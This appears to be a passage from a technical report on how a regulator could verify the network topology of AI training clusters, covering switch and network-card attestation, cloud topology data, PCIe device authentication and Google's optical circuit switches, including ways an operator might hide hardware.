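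| MACsec | Every packet since then came from a holder of the session key | How the two devices obtained the key |

Link encryption is far from universal in AI clusters. Broadcom (2026), which makes switch chips, lists MACsec as one of several security options for AI networks, along with PSP, which encrypts traffic between network cards. PSP shows which cards communicate but not which switch ports carry their traffic. Nvidia (2026) requires cloud companies that supply it with GPU capacity to use MACsec on the connection to Nvidia's own storage, but doesn't mention MACsec in its requirements for reporting on the back-end network.

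### Topology that clouds publish for scheduling

Cloud companies already give customers maps of their networks to help them schedule jobs. Nvidia requires its providers to offer an interface that lists, for each server, the back-end switches between it and the core of the network, each with a stable identifier. For racks such as the NVL72, the provider also has to give the identifier of the server's NVLink domain. But a "switch" in this list may be a physical switch or "a logical connectivity domain", meaning a group of equipment that the provider chooses to treat as one.

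*How Amazon EC2 topology works*, from Amazon's cloud business, AWS, gives an example of topology data with four servers and three layers of what AWS calls network nodes.

| Server | Top layer | Middle layer | Bottom layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Node 1 | Node 2 | Node 4 |
| 2 | Node 1 | Node 2 | Node 4 |
| 3 | Node 1 | Node 2 | Node 5 |
| 4 | Node 1 | Node 3 | Node 6 |

A scheduler can tell from this that servers 1 and 2 are closest together and server 4 is furthest away. The network in the example also has a node 7, which is missing from the reply because none of the servers is under it.

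A verifier can answer few questions with this data. The reply covers only running servers, so a server disappears from it when the customer switches it off. It doesn't list ports, link speeds or the number of links. All four servers share node 1, but the reply doesn't show whether the links through that node carry 50 Gbit/s or 50,000. Under the 2023 order, that difference could decide whether the servers belonged to one cluster or four. Nvidia's *AWS Topology Provider* explains that each node identifier stands for a group of physical switches with similar connections. AWS's *DescribeInstanceTopology* describes the result as a guide to relative proximity and warns that the interface is eventually consistent, so a reply can lag behind recent changes. AWS's sample reply has no signature.

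A signature on the reply would help less here than elsewhere, because a provider that is allowed to define a "switch" as any group of equipment can choose the groups in many ways, and almost none of the resulting maps would be false. An operator could rearrange its real network considerably and still sign an accurate reply.

The published data might be more useful as a record that customers hold. A provider has a commercial reason to give customers accurate replies, because false ones would slow their jobs. A regulator could collect several months of these replies from customers and compare them with the operator's topology statements for the same dates. Nvidia goes further and requires providers to send it logs from their switches and network managers, normally within 120 seconds. An operator can't easily rewrite a log it has already sent, although it could still falsify the log at the source.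 Regulators would need legal access to these records, and most customers don't have Nvidia's bargaining power to obtain them.

### Switches of different makers as witnesses

An Ethernet cluster can contain equipment from several manufacturers. Cisco (2026) describes clusters in which AMD's GPUs and network cards connect to Cisco's switches, and Cisco also offers Hyperfabric switches with Nvidia's GB300 racks. In these clusters, each cable between a server and a switch connects devices from different makers. If both devices signed their entries, someone who had stolen only one maker's signing keys could not falsify both entries.

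Cisco's design for 512 GPUs has 64 servers with eight GPUs each, and every GPU has its own AMD network card. Eight "leaf" switches connect to the cards, and four "spine" switches connect the leaves. Each switch has 128 ports of 400 Gbit/s. Every leaf uses 64 ports for cards and 64 for the spines, which fills all 512 spine ports. Of the cluster's 1,024 links, half connect an AMD card to a Cisco switch, and half connect two Cisco switches.

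The AMD cards' signatures would let a verifier detect a Cisco switch that reported a wrong neighbour for a declared server. An undeclared server could still be hidden, as in the toy cluster, if every switch connected to it reported false rows. The number and makers of those switches therefore matter more than the maker of the card.

Cabling affects how many switches must report false rows to hide a server. In Cisco's usual layout, called rail-optimised, the first card of every server connects to the first leaf, the second card to the second leaf, and so on, so hiding one server takes false rows from eight switches. In Cisco's alternative layout, all eight cards connect to the same leaf, so only that switch must report false rows. If the eight switches are the same model, one altered software release could falsify all of them. If four leaves came from Cisco and four from another maker, the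 operator would have to defeat both companies' protections, and defeating only one would leave the server with four visible cards.

Empty ports would be common even in clusters run by honest operators. Cisco recommends installing all twelve switches at the start when an operator plans to grow from 128 GPUs to 512, because re-cabling takes the cluster out of service. Such a cluster would begin with 384 unused leaf ports, and the verifier would need signed evidence that nothing was attached to them.

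Switches from two brands also aren't necessarily independent witnesses. Different companies build switches with the same Broadcom chips and run the same SONiC code, so one flaw could affect both. The problem is worse when the operator writes the software itself, as Meta does with its FBOSS switch operating system. The two switches on a link could then have genuine certificates from different manufacturers and sign independently, even though the operator's software wrote both records of the link.

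Makers also describe their equipment differently. One system may name a port by its position on the front panel and another by an internal number, and in Cisco's design each 800 Gbit/s socket carries two 400 Gbit/s links. OpenConfig's vendor-neutral data models could give the verifier a common way to list ports and neighbours. Signed evidence is harder to reconcile across makers, because RFC 9684 covers devices with a TPM, while Cisco's white paper describes its own security module and identity certificate. The verifier would also need each maker's root certificate and list of approved software.

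Finally, some mismatches would have innocent causes. A technician might move a cable between the two readings, or a replacement card might not yet be in the inventory. A verifier would have to query both ends again before treating a mismatch as evidence of tampering. If the mismatch persisted, the verifier would know that at least one row was false but not which one, and would probably have to send an inspector to look at the cable.

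### What the Ultra Ethernet specification provides

The Ultra Ethernet Consortium would be a natural place for manufacturers to agree on a common signed format, since its specification already covers network cards, links and switches. So far the specification does little for a verifier, because it leaves routing to existing protocols and manages endpoints, where network cards send and receive, separately from switches. *Ultra Ethernet's Design Principles and Architectural Innovations* (2025) explains that the designers wanted operators to be able to use their existing networks. A switch therefore needs only two common features, spreading traffic over parallel paths and marking packets when a queue builds up. Requiring switches to sign their port tables would conflict with that aim.

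According to slides by Opsasnick on the International Telecommunication Union's website, the specification also has the two devices on a link use LLDP to advertise how many separate channels they support for a method of preventing packet loss. Networks that use this method would have LLDP messages on more of their links, so fewer live ports would lack a named neighbour, though the messages would still be unsigned.

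The specification's security features work between endpoints. Endpoints that share keys form a "secure domain" and encrypt the traffic they exchange. An administrator, which the specification defines only in the abstract, manages the domain. From the administrator's list of members, a verifier could learn which endpoints could communicate under the domain's keys, and the list would stay accurate even if the operator rearranged the switches. But the list would not identify ports or cables, and the operator would normally run the administrator. The specification also makes encryption optional for dedicated AI training clusters and requires it only for clouds, so the clusters of most interest to a regulator might have no secure domain.

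The current version, 1.0.3, dates from July. Ultra Ethernet Consortium's *UE Specification 1.0.3 release notes* (2026) list corrections, clarifications and support for faster links, none of which concern topology or device attestation. The security chapter's headings range from joining a secure domain to key rotation and replay protection. Its part on switches covers congestion marking and packet trimming, in which a switch shortens a packet instead of dropping it.

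## Smart network cards and data processing units

A cable from a scale-out switch to a server ends at a network card, which also connects to the server's internal hardware. A signed statement from the card could therefore link the server's GPUs to the map of the wider network. Without such a statement, that link depends on the operator's inventory.

### What the card can observe

A server's network card attaches to the PCIe bus, the standard connection between processors, GPUs, storage drives and add-in cards. Nvidia's GB300 compute tray has four GPUs, two CPUs and four ConnectX-8 cards, according to Nvidia's *System Hardware & Components*. A 16-lane PCIe link connects the GPU to the card, according to Nvidia's *Platform Software and Configuration*, and the card can copy data directly between the GPU's memory and the network.

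An ordinary network card has little information about the GPU it serves. The server's processor lists the devices on the bus, and a driver gives the card the memory addresses to read. The card needs only those addresses, not the identity of the GPU that owns them.

The ConnectX-8 is better placed to identify connected devices because Nvidia built a PCIe switch into it. Burstein (2025) described the card in *ConnectX-8 SuperNIC* as "the ASIC that connects the GPU to the outside world" (an ASIC is a chip made for one purpose). On the GB300, the built-in switch carries traffic among the network, the GPU, the CPU and the storage drives. The card's firmware could therefore, in principle, identify the device on each of its PCIe ports.

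A card can find out which switch port it is connected to. An InfiniBand card can query the nearest switch, as the subnet manager does, and an Ethernet card can read the switch's LLDP messages. Cards also count the traffic that passes through them.

One card may connect to several switches. Burstein's slides show an 800 Gbit/s connection split into eight links of 100 Gbit/s that lead to separate planes. This lets a network with two levels of switches connect about 128,000 GPUs, compared with about 2,000 using standard cards. A switch in one plane provides no evidence of the others, but a signed list of a card's ports would reveal a plane that the operator had left out of its network map.

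### What a ConnectX-9 signs

Nvidia's cards return signed measurements over SPDM, the protocol that the NVLink switch trays also use, but they don't currently sign a list of ports. Nvidia's *ConnectX-9 Measurements* documents what its newest card returns. Version 1.3.0 has 51 numbered entries. Of these, 31 are reserved and carry no information, and the other 20 fall into a few groups.

| Entries | Content | Relevance to links and GPUs |
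|---|---|---|
| 1 | A version number, apparently of the list itself | None |
| 2, 11, 15, 16 | Hashes of the card's firmware | Identify the program that runs the ports, but not what the ports connect to |
| 3–6 | Hashes of firmware settings, some from Nvidia and some from the server's maker | May indicate what kind of server the card was made for |
| 7–10, 18 | Firmware version numbers and the oldest versions the card accepts | None |
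| 12, 13 | Hashes of the hardware configuration | None that a verifier could read |
| 14, 50 | Status and details of debug tokens, which unlock test functions | Warn that the card's other statements may be unreliable |
| 17, 51 | Manufacturer and model codes | Identify the type of card |

No entry explicitly identifies a link, a neighbour or a GPU. Most couldn't do so even indirectly, because Nvidia publishes reference values for them that must match every card with the same firmware. Entry 13 has no reference value and may differ between cards, but it is a hash, so a verifier couldn't extract a GPU's identity from it even if Nvidia had included one. Nothing in the description suggests that it did.

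If all four servers in the toy cluster used the same model of ConnectX-9 with the same firmware, their cards would return nearly identical lists of measurements. Moving card 4 to another building would not change its measurements.

The list of measurements would still be useful if the card later signed a list of its ports. The documented measurements on an InfiniBand switch may omit the firmware that answers queries about ports, but entry 11 on the ConnectX-9 is a hash of the network firmware, so a verifier could check the program that produces the port list. The debug entries matter for the same reason. One bit of entry 14 records whether someone has applied a given token since the last reset, even if the token is no longer in use, and every bit is clear in the published value.

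Nvidia also has room to extend the list. In version 1.3.0, it used entry 18, which had been reserved in version 1.2.0, for the minimum firmware versions. A new entry could contain each network neighbour's identity and port number. Like a switch, the card would have to read its ports after each request arrived. The neighbour's identity should come from a certificate, since an operator can change a card's GUID.

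### Certificates created at startup

Nvidia's *ConnectX-9 Certificates* describes a chain of six certificates, L1 to L6. L1 to L3 are part of the card's firmware image. Nvidia adds L4 during manufacturing and stores it in write-protected memory. The card creates L5 and L6 each time it starts and keeps them in volatile memory.

L5 contains a hash of the hardware configuration and of the first firmware that Nvidia can update. L6 contains a hash of the firmware that runs afterwards, and the card signs its measurements with the L6 key. Entries 15 and 16 in the measurement list repeat the two hashes, so a verifier can compare them with those in the certificates.

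The design, known as DICE, makes the certificate evidence about the firmware. If an operator managed to load altered firmware, the signature might still be valid, but L6 would contain the wrong hash. The verifier has to trust the hardware and early code that create L5 and L6, as it does for the first measurement on a switch.

SPDM lets a device hold several certificate chains in numbered slots. Slot 0 holds Nvidia's chain, and customers can load their own into the others, as a cloud company might do to recognise its own cards. An outside verifier should insist on the chain in slot 0, because an operator controls the contents of its own certificates.

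A regulator could also use a spare slot itself. After an inspector saw card 4 in server 4, the regulator could load a certificate recording the visit. The card could then prove that it was the one the inspector saw, but not that it was still in server 4, because the certificate would stay on the card if the operator moved it.

### BlueField and the host's administrator

A data processing unit (DPU) is a network card with its own processors and operating system, so it can run programs that the server's main processor doesn't control. Nvidia's version, BlueField, uses Arm cores. Nvidia's *Modes of Operation* describes three ways to run BlueField.

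In NIC mode, a BlueField-3's Arm cores are inactive and the device works as an ordinary ConnectX card. In DPU mode, the Arm cores control the network functions, and the server's traffic passes through a virtual switch that they manage. That switch can inspect the first packet of each new connection and then let the hardware forward the rest. A program on the DPU could therefore record every machine the server exchanged data with.

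DPU mode could also help with the InfiniBand maps described earlier. In this mode, OpenSM and the usual discovery tools run only on the DPU's Arm cores, and the server cannot access them. If the operator supplied the management keys, a verifier's program on the DPU could sweep the subnet from inside the server.

When a BlueField runs in ordinary DPU mode, the server's administrator can still update its firmware and change its mode. Zero Trust mode removes this access and gives control to the data center's administrator, who works through the card's Arm cores or a separate management controller. In this mode, the operator can block the server from reading the card's hardware counters, using its tracing function or installing firmware.

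Like Oracle's controls, this separation protects the data center from its customers. It is less useful to a regulator, because the data center's administrator can turn off Zero Trust mode with one command on the Arm cores.

The card's measurements also don't show which mode it is in. Nvidia's *BlueField-3 Measurements* lists 11 entries, which cover firmware hashes, counters that prevent a return to old firmware, security settings and the type of device. None records the mode. The settings may affect one of the hashes, but Nvidia publishes no reference values for those, so a verifier would need some other way to interpret them.

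The list also includes Arm firmware but not the operating system or the programs that run on it. A program that recorded connections would have the same problem as the port-reading program on a switch, because it would start after the documented measurements end.

A BlueField card has two roots of trust, one covering the Arm cores and network hardware and the other covering the card's management controller. Nvidia's *DPU BMC SPDM Attestation via Redfish* explains how a remote party can request signed measurements from either one through that controller, supplying its own 32-byte random number. The examples use the administrator's password to log in, and the controller logs every request. The interface supports only certificate slot 0, so a regulator who had loaded a certificate into another slot would need a different way to use that certificate.

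The DPU's position in the server limits what it can record. In a GB300 rack, each tray has one BlueField card for storage and management traffic, while the four ConnectX-8 cards carry the training traffic. A program on that BlueField could miss the back-end network entirely.

Nvidia changed this in the Vera Rubin rack. Its BlueField Astra design connects the tray's BlueField-4 DPU directly to each ConnectX-9 card. Nvidia says this is the first time the DPU controls all network traffic to and from the compute node. The DPU configures and monitors the ConnectX-9 cards without using the server's processor, and a customer on that server can't change the settings.

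The training data still bypasses the DPU. Nvidia gives each tray four back-end paths of 1.6 Tbit/s through the ConnectX-9 cards and one path of 800 Gbit/s through BlueField-4. The DPU receives monitoring data about the faster paths but not their packets.

BlueField-4 could nevertheless be a good witness for a Vera Rubin tray. It could request certificates and neighbour information from every ConnectX-9 over the direct connections, then sign the combined result. An operator would probably have to rewire the tray to relay one of those requests to another device, whereas a request sent through the server's software would be easier to divert.

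Nvidia doesn't describe such a statement. Version 5.0 of Nvidia's attestation document lists the ConnectX-7, 8 and 9, BlueField-3 and the sixth-generation NVLink switch chip as supporting SPDM, but not BlueField-4. That version dates from March 2026, according to Nvidia's *Document Revision History*, and Nvidia has since issued version 6.0. The cloud company also chooses the software on BlueField-4, so a verifier would need to approve that software or supply its own.

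### Amazon's Nitro cards

AWS, Amazon's cloud business, separates the card from the server even more strictly. *The components of the Nitro System* describes cards that AWS designs and programs itself. They are self-contained computers that attach to the server's main board over PCIe, and all the server's network and storage traffic goes through them.

The main card, the Nitro Controller, is the server's root of trust. It starts from code in read-only memory and checks each later stage of its own software. If it finds a change, the keys that unlock the remaining software stay unavailable and AWS takes the server out of service. A separate Nitro Security Chip holds the server's processors in reset until the controller has checked the main board's firmware. The chip also stops those processors from rewriting firmware later, even when a customer rents the entire machine.

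Wilson (2026) states in *Overview of the AWS Nitro System* that nobody can log in to these servers, including AWS's own staff, and that AWS authenticates and logs every administrative command. The security firm NCC Group reviewed the design in 2023. For a newer component, the Nitro Isolation Engine, AWS has written 330,000 lines of machine-checked proof that one customer's virtual machine can't obtain another's data. This evidence supports AWS's promises about customer privacy, but none of it concerns cabling.

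AWS (2025) introduced attestation for its rented servers, including those with GPUs, so that customers could verify the software running on them. According to AWS's *NitroTPM Attestation Document contents*, the signed attestation document mainly contains hashes of the boot software and the operating system. It has no field for a network link, a network card or a GPU.

The document also contains little information about AWS's own software. Registers 0 and 1 normally measure the earliest startup code, which AWS controls, but AWS fixes them at constant values so that it can update that code safely. The Nitro Hypervisor, the program that divides a server into virtual machines, signs the document and runs on the server's main processors. The Nitro Controller card loads the hypervisor but doesn't sign the document.

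If AWS extended the document to cover topology, a regulator would have to trust AWS completely. AWS makes the card, writes its firmware, controls the signing keys and operates the cluster, so no outside manufacturer would contradict a false statement. A signed statement would still be somewhat better evidence than a spreadsheet. To falsify it, AWS would have to write and distribute false firmware. That would probably involve more people than editing a database, and each of them could inform the regulator.

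### Which GPUs are behind the card

A verifier with valid measurements from card 1 in the toy cluster and valid attestation reports from eight GPUs can't tell from this evidence whether the GPUs are in server 1 or in another building, or whether server 1 contains eight more GPUs that the operator didn't present. The certificates on a GPU and on a network card don't refer to each other, and neither device's report contains the other's identity.

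Software on the server can already pair network cards with their GPUs. Nvidia's *GPUDirect RDMA Testing* shows the output of the rdma_topo tool on a GB300 tray. Each line gives the PCIe addresses of a ConnectX-8 card and its GPU, such as card 0000:03:00.0 and GPU 0009:06:00.0. An engineer needs this pairing to test the fast path between the two devices.

A regulator could place little weight on the tool's output, because the tool runs under an administrator's control and doesn't sign what it produces. PCIe addresses also describe positions on one server's bus, so another tray of the same design could have the same addresses.

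Signing network traffic would help only in part. *TNIC* (2025) describes a research network card with an added hardware unit between the PCIe connection and the network. The unit creates a certificate for each message, which other parties can check, and prevents a sender from giving different versions of the same message to different receivers. A verifier with a sample of these messages could establish which cards had exchanged data, but not which GPU had produced a message, because the unit handles data after it has left the GPU's memory.

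Alpay and Alpay aim to tie a GPU's timing fingerprint to a network location without using the manufacturer's keys, since ordinary vendor attestation doesn't show where a machine is. This could help a customer check that a cloud company had supplied the promised GPU. But a network location is much less precise than a card or a switch port, so the method couldn't establish which of the candidate GPUs in server 1 used card 1.

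### Traffic that never reaches the card

A verifier can't reliably infer the number of GPUs from the amount of data a card sends, because GPUs also exchange data over NVLink. According to Nvidia's *Network Logical Architecture*, the four network cards in a GB300 tray have a combined bandwidth of 3,200 Gbit/s, or 100 GB/s per GPU. Each GPU can send nine times as much over NVLink.

Training software takes advantage of this difference. In one common method, the GPUs in each server first add up their gradients over NVLink, and the servers then exchange only the totals. If the servers pass the data around a ring, each one sends

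2 × (N − 1) / N × G

where N is the number of servers and G is the size of the gradients. With four servers and 100 GB of gradients, each server sends 150 GB per round. The number of GPUs in a server doesn't appear in the formula. If the operator put sixteen GPUs in server 1, card 1 would still send 150 GB, and its traffic counter could be perfectly accurate without revealing the extra eight.

A GPU in a GB300 tray can also pass data to the CPU, which can send it through the BlueField card to the front-end network. A ConnectX card would not record that transfer. A verifier would therefore need evidence from every card in the server, including any that the operator had not declared.

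How much local traffic a card can observe depends on the server. In servers with RTX PRO 6000 GPUs, Nvidia connects two GPUs to each ConnectX-8 card. The card's built-in PCIe switch also carries data between those GPUs, so the card could in principle count that traffic. It cannot observe the NVLink traffic in a GB300 rack, which a developer would more likely use for a very large training run.

Independent monitoring equipment has the same difficulty. Baker and colleagues consider placing taps, which copy passing traffic, at network cards, InfiniBand connections or switches. The taps would save random samples of the data entering and leaving the accelerators, and a verifier would compare the samples with the code the operator had declared. Baker and colleagues expect taps on NVLink or on a GPU's memory connections to be very difficult to install.

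*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a tap on the front-end network that does not depend on a processor that both the operator and the verifier trust. The tap would help detect an operator sending out the results of hidden work, but it doesn't directly prevent the work. The paper also suggests taps on the back-end network to capture the data used in the computation. Those taps would have to handle far more traffic, since the back-end cards of one GB300 tray can send 32 times the 100 Gbit/s that the paper sets as the minimum speed for its front-end device.

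### Device authentication over PCIe

A verifier could connect a card to its GPUs through the server's processor, which has a link to both. Newer versions of the PCIe standard support this. A processor can use SPDM to request a device's certificates and encrypt the link to that device. A related protocol, TDISP, lets a confidential virtual machine accept a device after the device's settings are locked. On server 1, the full exchange might run as follows.

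1. The verifier sends a random number to a measured program in a confidential virtual machine.
2. The program requests signed reports from card 1 and the eight GPUs over PCIe.
3. The processor encrypts its links to all nine devices, so the operator can't substitute another device after the check.
4. The program hashes the nine reports together with the random number, and the processor signs the hash in a quote.
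5. The verifier checks the quote, the program's measurement and the nine reports.

*Decentralized Compute on Untrusted Hardware Using Intel TDX and Encrypted CVMs* (2026) describes a network that rents GPU servers from owners it doesn't trust. Its software already places Nvidia's GPU report inside a quote from Intel's processor, so one signature covers both. The system repeats the check while the server runs, but it doesn't include a report from the network card.

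The same system records the server's internet address at the first successful check, which makes it harder for an owner to move the virtual machine elsewhere. An operator of a large data center could get around this fairly easily, since it controls its own addresses and could forward traffic from another building through the recorded address.

*EAT Attestation Result (EAR) profile for Intel® Trust Domain Extensions (TDX)* (Kostal, Yeluri and colleagues, 2026) proposes a common format for combined results from confidential virtual machines with Nvidia GPUs in Microsoft's cloud. Engineers from Microsoft, Intel and Nvidia published the draft through the IETF in May, with a stated expiry date of November 22. Its stated scope covers the processor and the GPUs but does not mention network cards.

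Support in Linux, the operating system on most AI servers, is also incomplete. *PCI Device Authentication and Encryption*, a talk at the Linux Plumbers Conference in December 2025, described two competing efforts, one centred on authenticating devices and the other on assigning devices to confidential virtual machines. Linux developers had just merged the second, which did not yet include device authentication.

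The merged code became part of Linux 6.19. Kernel Newbies' *Linux 6.19* (2026) dates the release to February 8 and lists PCIe link encryption among the new features. Later that month, Kardashevskiy (2026) posted further changes for AMD processors in *PCI/TSM* and described four phases of work, the last of which was device attestation, with its certificates and measurements.

Even with complete support, the exchange above could not rule out additional devices in the server, because a virtual machine can access only the devices that the operator assigns to it. The operator could assign card 1 and eight GPUs to the verifier's virtual machine and keep eight more GPUs in the same server for another virtual machine. The quote would prove only that the first nine devices were present.

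A signed list of every PCIe port on the ConnectX-8's built-in switch, including the empty ones, may be a better source for that part of the evidence. The card has 48 PCIe lanes, and a GPU in a GB300 tray uses 16. If 16 go to the processor, at most two GPUs can attach at full width, which a verifier could check against the list. The list would have to give the width of each link and the type of device on it, because an operator could attach more GPUs over narrower links or through another switch.

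Linux's new framework partly allows for a switch to play this role. Williams (2025) describes how devices below a switch can also become candidates for protected use once the system has connected to the switch's security manager. If the ConnectX switch had such a manager, the card could take part in protecting its GPU and perhaps sign a statement about it. Nvidia's datasheet for the ConnectX-9 lists SPDM attestation and several kinds of network encryption among its security features, but neither PCIe link encryption nor TDISP.

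Nvidia could also follow its H100 design, in which GPUs and NVLink switches sign lists of each other's identifiers. The network card would request the GPU's certificate over their PCIe link and add the GPU's identity to its signed measurements, and the GPU would do the same for the card. A verifier could then match the two lists without relying on the server's drivers. The verifier would also need the GPUs' NVLink lists, since a GPU with no PCIe link to the card can still send data through a GPU that has one.

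## Optical circuit switches

InfiniBand, NVLink and Ethernet switches exchange messages with the devices at the other ends of their cables, so each can list its neighbours. An optical circuit switch exchanges no such messages. It steers light from one fibre into another without reading the data. Google uses these switches to connect its own AI accelerators, called tensor processing units (TPUs), and its software changes the connections tens of thousands of times a day.

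### How mirrors join two fibres

*Mission Apollo* (Urata, Liu et al., 2022) describes Palomar, the switch that Google designed for its data centers. A tiny mirror deflects light from an incoming fibre to a second mirror, which sends it into the chosen outgoing fibre. The mirrors tilt about two axes, so any of the 136 fibre positions on one side can connect to any of the 136 on the other, but only to one at a time. Palomar does not read packets, so the same switch works at any data rate. It uses at most 108 watts.

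Palomar monitors its mirrors by shining infrared light on them, and software uses camera images of the reflections to correct their angles. According to *Lightwave Fabrics* (Liu, Urata and colleagues, 2023), this light has a wavelength of 850 nanometres, while the data travels at around 1,300. The cameras therefore record where each mirror points, but not whether the fibre carries data. Some other designs have a light detector for each mirror, which could at least show that something is transmitting.

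An optical circuit switch could sign a statement that port 12 connects to port 70, but it could not give the serial number, GUID or type of the device at either end. Its statement could be false in fewer ways than an Ethernet switch's, because neighbouring devices supply none of its content. A server can give an Ethernet switch a false name, but it can't affect a camera image of the optical switch's mirrors. The operator could still change the software that interprets the image.

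Optical switches also don't appear in the neighbour lists of other equipment. If an optical circuit joins two Ethernet switches, each lists the other as its direct neighbour in LLDP. A verifier with only those lists could map the current connections accurately but would have no indication that software could rearrange them within a second.

### The cabling of a TPU pod

*TPU v4* (Jouppi, Kurian and colleagues, 2023) gave the first full account of how Google joins its AI chips with optical switches. The basic unit is a block of 64 chips, which fills one rack. Copper cables connect the chips in a 4 × 4 × 4 grid. Each of the grid's six faces has 16 optical links, so a block has 96.

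A full pod has 64 blocks, or 4,096 chips. Each block has 96 fibre links to the optical switches, for a total of 6,144. *Resiliency at Scale* (Zu, Ghaffarkhah and colleagues, 2024) gives the same total. The links from opposite faces of a block go in pairs to the same switch, so each block connects to all 48 switches with two links each, and each switch receives 2 × 64 = 128 links. When all the blocks are in use, the switches hold 3,072 circuits, since each circuit joins two links.

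Palomar has eight more ports for testing and repairs. Across 48 switches, those ports could connect four extra blocks, or 256 chips, so a topology statement would have to include the spare ports.

A circuit can only join two ports on the same switch (*Throughput-Optimized Networks at Scale*, 2026), so no mirror setting can connect the pod to a rack whose fibres end at other switches. An inspector who traced all the fibres could therefore establish the largest possible pod, and the result would hold until someone moved a fibre. The inspector would also have to check that no port led to another optical switch, since Urata and colleagues mention chaining switches to build larger networks.

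*Inside the eighth-generation TPU* (Gupta and Mugazambi, 2026) describes the TPU 8t, the training version of Google's current generation, with 9,600 chips in a pod. ServeTheHome's *Google’s TPUv8s for Training and Inference at Hot Chips 2026* (2026) reports that the pod fills 300 racks, which works out to 32 chips per rack. If Google has kept blocks of 64 chips with 96 optical links, the pod has 150 blocks and 14,400 links. With 48 switches, each would carry 300 links, so Google would need larger switches than Palomar or more of them.

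A pod of TPU 8i chips, which are designed mainly for running trained models, has 36 groups of 32 chips joined through optical switches. Up to 1,024 of its 1,152 chips are active. A statement listing only the circuits in use could leave out 128 installed chips that software could bring into use later.

A pod's optical switches also don't carry all the traffic. Google's Virgo network, which uses packet switches, can link more than 134,000 TPU 8t chips. A verifier would need separate evidence about that network, even with a complete optical record.

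### One set of cables, many topologies

The chips in a TPU v4 pod normally form a torus, a grid in which the last chip in each row connects back to the first. Customers choose the size and shape of their section of the pod, which Google calls a slice. A slice of 512 chips can be a cube of 8 × 8 × 8 or a long block of 4 × 4 × 32. Liu and colleagues found that a model with 70 billion parameters trained 3.32 times as fast on a 4 × 4 × 256 pod as on a 16 × 16 × 16 one, so operators have a good commercial reason to rearrange the network for each job.

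Suppose a pod has only four racks of 64 chips. The switches for two of the three dimensions join each rack to itself, and the 16 switches for the remaining dimension join racks to one another. Each of those 16 switches has one outgoing and one incoming link from every rack. The table gives four of the 24 ways to set them.

| Setting | Rack 1's outgoing link goes to | Rack 2's | Rack 3's | Rack 4's | Largest group |
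|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | Rack 2 | Rack 3 | Rack 4 | Rack 1 | 256 chips |
| Q | Rack 2 | Rack 1 | Rack 4 | Rack 3 | 128 chips |
| R | Rack 4 | Rack 3 | Rack 2 | Rack 1 | 128 chips |
| S | Rack 1 | Rack 2 | Rack 3 | Rack 4 | 64 chips |

A full pod has 64 racks, so each switch has 64! possible settings, or about 10^89. Switching between them doesn't require moving any cables. An operator limited to 200 chips could sign a true statement under setting Q and change to setting P a moment later. Each statement is therefore reliable only for the period between two changes.

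Even a statement for every period could mislead, because an operator can alternate between settings Q and R. Under Q, racks 1 and 2 average their gradients, and so do racks 3 and 4. Under R, rack 2 averages with rack 3, and rack 4 with rack 1. After both steps, all four racks have the average of all four sets of gradients, although no connected group had more than 128 chips at any time. To detect this, a verifier would have to combine all the circuits from a window of time and measure the largest group in the combined map, which here has 256 chips. The window should be at least as long as the interval between gradient exchanges.

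### How quickly and how often the mirrors move

Palomar's mirrors switch in milliseconds. Urata and colleagues report that most commercial optical switches take 10 to 20 milliseconds, limited by control software and the time it takes to position the mirrors. Their survey also includes robots that move fibres on a patch panel, which take minutes per connection. At two minutes each, one robot would need more than two hours to change 64 connections. A regulator that wanted statements about the topology to stay true for longer could prefer slow switches, but the operator would lose much of the flexibility it bought the switches for.

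In a TPU v4 pod, a program called the Pod Manager controls all the optical switches. Zu and colleagues describe how it sets up a job.

1. The customer requests a shape, and Google's job scheduler picks a set of free blocks.
2. The Pod Manager gives each block a position in the torus and works out which blocks should be neighbours.
3. It compares the circuits this requires with a stored copy of the current settings.
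4. It sends the switches commands for the circuits that have to change.
5. Once the circuits are ready, the chips identify their neighbours, and software compares the result with the requested shape.

An 8 × 8 × 8 job uses eight blocks, which take eight circuits on each of the 48 switches, or 384 in total. Zu and colleagues report "many tens of thousands" of circuit changes per pod per day. At 50,000 changes a day, a pod would average one every 1.7 seconds, though the changes come in bursts when jobs start.

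Hardware failures cause some of the changes. The failure rates that Zu and colleagues report imply that a pod loses roughly one of its 1,024 machines every day or two. When a machine fails, the scheduler moves the affected job to healthy blocks. According to Google's *Our eighth generation TPUs*, optical switching reconfigures the TPU 8t around failures without human intervention. A verifier therefore could not treat an unannounced change as suspicious in itself.

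Once a TPU v4 job starts, its topology stays the same until the job stops. If a link goes down, the software signals the scheduler to restart the job. An operator who rearranged the mirrors to hide racks from a surprise inspection would therefore interrupt training, as would one who disconnected a server on InfiniBand.

That protection may not last, since Jouppi and colleagues say that the switch itself does not require a fixed topology. *ACOS* (2026) proposes a network that changes its circuits during training, and credits *Photonic Rails in ML Datacenters* (2025) with observing that such changes are practical. In such a network, the mirrors would move many times during an ordinary run, and an inspector could learn little from a single reading.

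### Port map, change log and signed ends

A verifier would need evidence of an optical layer's current circuits, every change to them since the last check, and the identities of the devices at both ends of each circuit.

The port map is the easiest to produce. Palomar runs Linux on its own processor, with much of the same software as Google's packet switches, so it could sign a report in the way described earlier for other switches. The report should list all 136 ports and give both the measured positions of the mirrors and the commands the switch received.

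For the change log, the switch could use a TPM's extend operation. Each time it moved a mirror, it would add a hash of the change to a register:

new value = H(old value ‖ H(time, old circuit, new circuit))

The verifier would start from a signed port map, apply each change in the log, and check the log against the latest quote, as it would with a startup log. At 50,000 changes a day, each of the 48 switches would record about 1,000, which a TPM could easily handle. At 100 bytes per entry, the pod's log would total about 5 MB a day.

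The log also has to cover restarts, because a restart clears the register and the mirrors lose their positions when the power fails. The clock information in a TPM quote includes a count of restarts, so the verifier could at least detect that a restart had happened. The verifier would also have to know that the approved software logs every mirror movement. An administrator with full control of the switch might otherwise send voltages to the mirrors without using that software.

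Neither the map nor the log identifies the chips. If an operator moved the fibre on port 12 from a declared rack to a hidden one, the switch's record would not change. The evidence has to come from the TPUs, which already discover their neighbours at the start of each job. If each TPU obtained its neighbour's certificate over the link and signed the result, the verifier could match the signed results with the circuits. After such a move, the declared rack would be missing a neighbour, and the switch would have a circuit that no declared chip had signed for. Zu and colleagues describe no signature on either the discovery results or the switch settings.

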